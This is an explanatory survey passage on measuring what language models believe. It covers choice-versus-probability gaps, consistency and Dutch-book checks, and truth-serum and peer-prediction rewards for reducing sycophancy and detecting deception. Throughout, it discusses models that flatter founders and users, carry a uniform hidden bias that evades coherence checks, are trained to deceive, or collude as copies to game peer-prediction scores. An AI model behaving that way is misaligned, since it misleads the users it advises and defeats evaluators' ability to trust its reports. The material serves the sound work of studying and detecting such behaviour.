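In a finance experiment by Zheng (*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, May 2026), irrelevant images changed models' choices but hardly changed their stated probabilities. Eight GPT models chose repeatedly between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the models had to learn from the results which kind they had.

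Before each choice, the model saw an image, such as a celebration or a defeated sports team, and described the memories the image evoked. The model was told that the image had nothing to do with the investment. After the choice, the model saw the stock's result and stated the probability that the stock was good. If that probability is p, the stock earns 10p − 5 dollars on average, so it beats the bond only when p is above 80%.

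Zheng ranked the images from most negative to most positive and divided them into ten groups. Each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng describes this as a 16.8-point effect over ten steps, but there are only nine steps from the lowest group to the highest, so the effect is about 15 points. Each step changed the stated probability by only 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant.

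Anyone who inferred beliefs from the choices alone would wrongly conclude that happy images made the models more optimistic about the stock. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, the images seem to have moved the decision threshold and left z almost unchanged. Their test with a two-part z could not have found this effect, because their prompts included nothing like the images.

The order of the questions explains part of the result. The model made its choice soon after seeing the image, but gave its probability later, after seeing new evidence about the stock. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, positive images raised it by a small but statistically significant amount. The images also had less effect on the GPT-5 models than on older ones.

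The models also bought the stock far more often than their stated probabilities justified, even when Zheng removed the images or told the models to base the choice only on their stated probability. The images therefore don't explain the whole gap between probabilities and choices. They also aren't clear evidence of a side motive, since nobody stood to gain from a particular answer.

### Question format and the size of an update

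The format of a question can also change how far a stated probability moves in response to new evidence. Jhang (2026) measured this in *Hearsay or Fact?* using short descriptions of everyday scenes. Each scene had one added sentence that made a conclusion more likely and another that made it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The models gave their probabilities with and without the added sentence in separate conversations.

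In all 15 combinations of model and settings that Jhang tested, the average probability moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15. Some reduction is reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence. But the "Someone said that" wording also caused more movements in the wrong direction, which simply giving hearsay less weight can't explain. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of movements in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

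Jhang also compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. Extreme answers here are those of at most 5% or at least 95%:

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
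| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Fewer extreme answers can be useful, because a model that starts at 100% can't raise its estimate in response to supporting evidence. But the five-estimate format also removed more than two-thirds of OLMo-2-7B's movement. Averaging the estimates explains part of this loss in some models. When Jhang used only the estimate that Qwen3-8B weighted most heavily, the model's movement rose from 10.7 to 14.0 points.

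The dataset records only the direction of movement, so it can't show whether either format gives the right amount. In a test of sycophancy, the choice of format could affect the answers more than the pressure does. An evaluator who asked for one estimate before the founder spoke and five afterwards could mistake the effect of changing the format for a response to the founder.

### Checking forecasts against each other

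Logical checks on forecasts don't require bets or outcomes. A start-up's chances of success and failure should add up to 100%, and its chance of earning $10 million can't exceed its chance of earning $1 million. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives formulas for scoring violations of such rules. For the second rule, the score is the excess divided by a measure of how uncertain the two forecasts are. Forecasts of 30% for $10 million and 20% for $1 million score about 0.16, while 11% and 1% score about 0.30, because the uncertainty measure is smaller for forecasts near zero.

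A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and forecasts are coherent only if nobody could make one against them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. A trader could buy $1 contracts on the two separate ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell one on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts would always cancel, leaving a profit of 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per contract.

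Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per contract for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example if it is certain that every share will rise by 150% tomorrow.

These checks can expose some side motives but not others. Suppose a model believes that a start-up has a 60% chance of success, but adds 0.98 to the log-odds of whatever the user asks about. It gives an 80% chance of success when asked about success, and a 64% chance of failure when asked about failure. The total of 144% exposes the lean towards "yes". If the model instead added the 0.98 to the log-odds of success, whichever question it was asked, it would give 80% for success and 20% for failure. These add up to 100%, so it would pass.

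In tests on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that a user's remark, "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", caused one of the largest increases in incoherence. The remark might be weak evidence about the share, but a coherent forecaster would adjust all the related forecasts together. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence. A single prompt is therefore useful for getting coherent forecasts, but an evaluator looking for bias should ask the questions separately, because a model that sees them together can make its answers agree.

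Different ways of reading probabilities from the same model can produce errors in opposite directions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The sums were about 26 points too low when the probabilities were taken from the model's first token, and about 5 points too high when the model stated them in words. A single belief could not explain both results without a separate correction for each method.

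Training for accuracy doesn't reliably fix incoherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on forecasting reduced violations by 15% overall on the Dutch-book measure, but increased violations between opposite questions by 46%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* trained a second model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When the second model didn't see the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the accuracy gain depended on the evidence behind the forecasts. An untrained model given the same task removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

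### Motives that the inferred belief would absorb

Smolin and Wilder's tasks gave models little reason to misreport, since no user hoped that the patient was healthy and no one profited from a particular forecast. The results show that capable models' answers were consistent with one another under these conditions, but they don't show that the answers would be candid under pressure to misreport.

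Their method could not detect a motive that affected every answer equally, just as MASK cannot detect a motive that affects both neutral and pressured answers. If the evidence supported 60% but the model added 0.98 to its log-odds in every answer and choice, all 16 answers would fit a z of 80%. Since a belief is whatever best explains a model's answers and choices, 80% would count as the model's belief in that setting.

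To expose such a motive, an evaluator could randomly assign each case to a neutral prompt or to one in which the user benefits from a high answer. The user's benefit must not itself be evidence about the case, as in the example of the hall owner and the rain forecast. Random assignment makes the cases in the two groups similar on average, so the evaluator can add one term for the motive's effect on stated probabilities and another for its effect on choices. The possible results would be:

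| Effect on stated probabilities | Effect on choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | The model shades what it says but not what it does |
| 0 | 0.98 | The motive changes the decision threshold |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | The motive changes the belief, or shifts both kinds of answer |

The evaluator would have to use the neutral prompts to fix the scale of z. Otherwise, a shift in stated probabilities could look like an opposite shift in choices.

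Resolved outcomes can be used to check the level of z. Suppose 60% of companies succeed in both groups. If z averages 60% with the neutral prompt and 80% with the other, the shift made the model less accurate. If z averages 80% in both groups, the outcomes show that the model was too optimistic, but not why.

Sun and colleagues' tasks would allow the same check without waiting, because the correct probability is known in advance. An evaluator could keep the data fixed and randomise who benefits from a high answer. If the model's statements and bets matched the data except when the user gained from a high number, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the mismatch. But such tasks look artificial, so a model might recognise that it is being tested.

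## Rewarding honest answers without an answer key

An evaluator can use an outcome or a known probability as an answer key, but many questions have neither. For example, if a founder closes a company and asks whether it would have succeeded with another year of funding, nobody will ever find out. The Brier score and other proper scoring rules compare a report with an outcome, so they can't score an answer to this question.

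Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with another respondent's answer. The original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer (Koren, 2026, *Theorist Toolbox*).

### Scoring one answer against another

Suppose two analysts study whether the closed company would have succeeded. Half of such companies would have, and each analyst independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. An analyst who concludes "yes" should expect the other to conclude "yes" with 68% probability (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The evaluator therefore treats a "yes" as a 68% forecast that the other analyst will say "yes", and a "no" as a 32% forecast, then applies the Brier score. If the other analyst is honest, an analyst who believes "yes" has an expected loss of 0.22 for saying "yes" and 0.35 for saying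 "no".

This works only if one analyst's conclusion is evidence about the other's. Otherwise, either answer an analyst could give would imply the same forecast of the other's answer, and an honest answer would score no higher than a dishonest one.

Another weakness, as Koren points out, is that honesty is only one of several equilibria, or situations in which nobody can gain by changing only their own answers. If both analysts say "yes" about every company, each has a loss of only 0.10, and neither can do better by switching to honest answers. They earn more than two honest analysts would, and the evaluator learns nothing from their answers.

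### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The evaluator in that example also had to know how often analysts agree in order to turn answers into forecasts. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, removes this requirement by having each respondent give an answer and forecast what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share.

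Suppose 70% of respondents answer "true" when everyone predicted 60%. Each "true" scores ln(0.7/0.6), or about 0.15. The other 30% answer "false", compared with a predicted 40%, so each "false" scores ln(0.3/0.4), or about −0.29. (When predictions differ, the method averages their logarithms.) Respondents also receive a score for their predictions, which is zero for a perfect prediction and about −0.02 for the 60% in this example. If the two parts have equal weight, the total across all respondents is zero.

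An unpopular answer can still earn a reward. If 30% of respondents had answered "false" when everyone predicted 20%, each "false" answer would have earned 0.41 and each "true" answer would have lost 0.13.

Honest answers have higher expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. In a large group of analysts like the two above, those who believe "yes" predict that 68% will say "yes", and those who believe "no" predict 32%. If the company would have succeeded, 80% say "yes", but the average prediction is only 58%. A "yes" then scores 0.31 and a "no" scores −0.62. If the company would have failed, the scores are reversed. An analyst who believes "yes" thinks there is an 80% chance that the company would have succeeded, and so expects to score 0.13 by saying "yes" and −0.43 by saying "no".

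The method has worked on people. In the experiments in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants reported which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and participants paid according to their scores made fewer such claims.

### Training a model on its own answers

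Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward. They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's mistaken opinion, and then checked them. For example, a user who lives in Yangon might say that it is the capital of Myanmar, and the question would be whether Naypyidaw is the capital. For each training question, a small model called SmolLM3-3B produced 64 responses, which acted as the respondents. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Training made responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, without using the correct answers.

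To measure sycophancy, Mytsyk and colleagues asked 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Training with the reward reduced these changes from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the opinion was present and fell by two percentage points when it was absent. The same procedure using the correct answers reduced changes to 5%, so the reward worked about as well without labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced them to 1% and needed about an eightieth of the computing.

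The effect was much less consistent in four other small models. Flips fell significantly only in Phi-3-mini, and only with the prompt that also asked for a prediction. For that model, the researchers' automatic rule for choosing a saved version picked one that always gave the same answer, so they had to choose a version by looking at its accuracy instead. A model that always gives the same answer never flips, so it would look perfectly candid to an evaluator who counted only flips.

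In a separate test with up to five rounds of pressure, all five models held their position longer after training, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them. A model can also score well in two of the test's three kinds of conversation by never changing its answer.

### What the proofs assume and cover

Mytsyk and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- The responses are independent samples from the model's own belief about the question. They share the same prior expectations about that belief, but none of them can observe it directly.
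- Each sampled answer is evidence about what the others will be.
- Sycophancy affects only the answer. Some responses report what the model believes, and the rest repeat the user's view regardless.

They prove three results from these assumptions. First, the best prediction is an honest one, whatever answer accompanies it. Second, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, both when everyone else is honest and when any fraction of the others is sycophantic. Third, a group cannot earn more from its answers by agreeing on a rule other than answering honestly.

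That last result still allows a tie, because the scores would be the same as under honesty if every response stated the opposite of what the model believed. To avoid this, the researchers rely on the model starting out mostly honest. If every response gives the user's answer and predicts that the others will too, they all score zero. Training then neither reinforces nor corrects this behaviour.

Honesty scores higher on average over many questions, but sycophancy can score higher on a single question. In one of the paper's examples, the responses' predictions are all close to 50%. If 90% of the model's honest answers agree with the user, always repeating the user's view scores 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honesty. If only 10% agree, repeating the user's view scores −1.61 and honesty still scores 0.37. Sycophancy scores higher only on questions where the model's honest answers mostly agree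 with the user.

Mytsyk and colleagues do not prove that training will reduce sycophancy. Most of their proofs require large groups of responses, which they approximate with 64. They also state that their results do not address correctness, since the reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

### Did the model defer or misread the question?

The assumption that sycophancy affects only the answer is based on the model's reasoning, in which it often argues for one conclusion before giving the opposite answer. In one training group, the question was whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user claimed that Erdenet was. The paper prints three of the responses, and in each the model reasons that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and then answers "false".

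Mytsyk and colleagues count these as cases of following the user. But in each one, the model first concludes that the user's statement is false and then answers "false", so it may have judged the wrong statement. If so, some of the fall in flips came from the model reading the question more carefully, not from removing a side motive.

The existing questions could distinguish misreading from deference. If a user insists that the Earth is flat and the question is whether it is flat, a model that judged the user's statement instead of the question would correctly answer "false", while a deferential model would answer "true". Misreading should therefore cause errors mainly on questions whose correct answer is "true", but deference should cause errors whether the correct answer is "true" or "false".

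The same group shows how the reward can go wrong. The three responses predicted that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say "true", so "false" was far more common among the responses than predicted and earned a positive score. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this problem to last until the predictions became more accurate. In four of the five training runs that used parts of the Bayesian Truth Serum, flips rose briefly before falling, but each version was run only once, so this could be chance.

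### Four rewards compared

To find out which feature of the reward mattered, Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with three alternatives. Peer Truth Serum doesn't use predictions. It rewards a response for matching another response, and the reward is larger if the model has rarely given that answer before. Matching on an answer given 20% of the time earns four times as much reward as matching on one given 80% of the time. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum uses predictions but compares each response with only two others. It guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium even in a group of three. The randomised version also keeps the group's total reward constant.

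| Reward | Change in flips, ordinary prompt | Change in flips, prompt asking for a prediction | Pays more for rarer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19.0 points | −18.5 points | Yes |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 points | −24.0 points | Yes |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 points | +0.5 points | No |
| Randomised robust version | +0.2 points | −3.6 points | No |

The rewards with the better guarantees for small groups did worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more reduces sycophancy, because an honest answer is rare in a group that mostly repeats the user's view.

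They also give two reasons for doubt. The robust versions score each response against two others instead of all 64, so their rewards are much noisier, and noise alone could explain why they failed. The second reason is more puzzling. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced flips by 13.6 points with the ordinary prompt and 20.9 with the other, even though that reward does not depend on the answer. The researchers suggest this may be because the model still read in its prompt that it would be rewarded for an answer "more common than expected". Another possibility is that predicting how people would answer the question taught the model to keep it separate from the user's statement, which would fit the misreading explanation.

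### Small experts and deceptive models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a form of peer prediction that works on long written answers. It has three roles. A source and a target each answer the question, and an expert, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely the target's answer is, with and without reading the source's answer first. The source earns

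ln(probability of the target's answer after reading the source's) − ln(probability before)

The source scores 0.92 if the expert's probability rises from 10% to 25%, and −0.69 if it falls from 10% to 5%. Every participant takes a turn as source and target, and the evaluator averages the scores. The expert never has to decide which answer is correct. An informative answer should help predict other people's answers, including their mistakes, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

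Qiu and colleagues tested this on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. Training on these scores worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

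Qiu and colleagues also compared how well peer prediction scores and a judge's ratings identified which copies of a model had instructions to deceive. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold, and generally improved as the gap grew. They explain that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself and has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms the expert's predictions more and lowers the source's score more.

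The pattern has exceptions. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. But when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was the expert and the participants had 7 billion parameters, the honest copy won only 44% of the time. When the expert was larger than the participants, with 7 billion parameters to their 1.5 billion, the honest copy won 81% of the time. The choice of expert therefore matters as well as its size, and Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers.

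The scores also predict correctness better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A forecast about a start-up depends heavily on general knowledge, so the founder has little reason to expect the mathematics result to carry over.

### Collusion and the replies to it

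Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that honesty is an equilibrium in their system when all participants and experts share the same prior, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. They then prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when priors differ, provided there are many participants and experts from the same varied population. Both results concern a single participant who considers lying while everyone else is honest, so they don't rule out several participants lying together.

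One objection is that the scores might only reward models for resembling an honest majority. Qiu and colleagues tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and models from different families, and found similar trends. To address the concern that they had only tested lies requested in a prompt, they also tested a model that training on human feedback had made misleading, and the results were similar.

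Qiu and colleagues describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored better than honesty once two or more of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, participants scored better on average by being honest, even when the others were mostly deceptive. But when three of the four were deceptive, comparing the actual scores of honest and deceptive participants gave mixed results.

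Copies of one model can act like colluders without communicating, because the same training gave them the same habits.

### Shared mistakes and shared motives

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) explains how peer prediction can reward answers that are easy to agree on instead of correct ones. When asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people will say Florida, although the correct answer is Maine. Someone who knows this may still say Florida if the payment depends on matching other people's answers.

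Their example of essay grading shows how strong this incentive can be. Graders can judge an essay's quality, its writing or its length. These are the chances that two graders agree under the paper's assumptions:

| What both graders judge | Chance of agreement | Relation to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | Direct |
| Writing | 82% | Good essays are usually well written |
| Length | 100% | None |

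Half of the essays are long, so graders who judged length would give varied grades that looked informative. A reward for agreement would be higher for them than for graders who judged quality, even though length is unrelated to quality.

Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy relies on experts often knowing what less informed people think. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine can predict that most people will say Florida, but few who say Florida expect anyone to say Maine. The Bayesian Truth Serum can use the same difference. If 20% of people say Maine and the average prediction was 4%, each "Maine" answer earns 1.61. But this requires a minority who know better, and copies of a single model may all share the same misconception.

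A founder's hopes, like the length of an essay, are visible to every copy of the model and may have little to do with the truth. If the copies all flatter the founder, their agreement earns nothing when they predicted the flattery, but it earns a reward when their predictions left it out. Mytsyk and colleagues asked the model what percentage of "people on Earth" would say "true", but scored its predictions against its own responses. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people would say "yes" about a start-up, but 80% of its responses to the founder say "yes". Each "yes" then earns 0.29 and each "no" earns −0.69, so training would initially encourage flattery. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate predictions can have this effect.

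A motive that affects every response can be mistaken for belief, as it can with MASK's neutral questions. If preference training has changed the model's reasoning so that 80% of its responses sincerely argue for "yes", those responses count as honest under the theorems.

### When agreement is useful evidence

Studies of language models confirm that agreement can be a poor guide to truth. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling many answers gave no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports no consistent gain on forecasting questions either, and finds that models often make the same mistakes. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models exchanged views, and some groups confidently agreed on false claims.

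Favouring surprisingly common answers does not always improve accuracy. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* used the method to combine four models' judgements on 871 code-review items. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote, though its confidence was better calibrated. The models had no incentive to score well and had learned from much of the same data. But an earlier paper, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023), found that surprisingly likely responses were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions.

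Agreement is more informative when models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several different models to help choose among 12 answers that one strong model had written to each problem. Choosing by agreement across models worked best on every benchmark hard enough to distinguish the selection methods. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it did as well as a selector that knew the correct answers. The paper attributes this to the models making largely independent errors. Models can get a mathematics problem wrong in many different ways, but a popular misconception can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

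Before relying on agreement, an evaluator can check for this problem by giving two models questions with known answers and counting how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This would reveal shared mistakes, but it could miss a shared tendency to please people, which might appear only when the models are answering someone they could please.

For the founder's question, the evaluator could therefore score the model's answers against those of copies that never saw the founder's message. Flattery aimed at this founder would no longer help predict the other answers, because the copies wouldn't share it. But they would still share the model's general optimism about start-ups, so the score would still reward that optimism.
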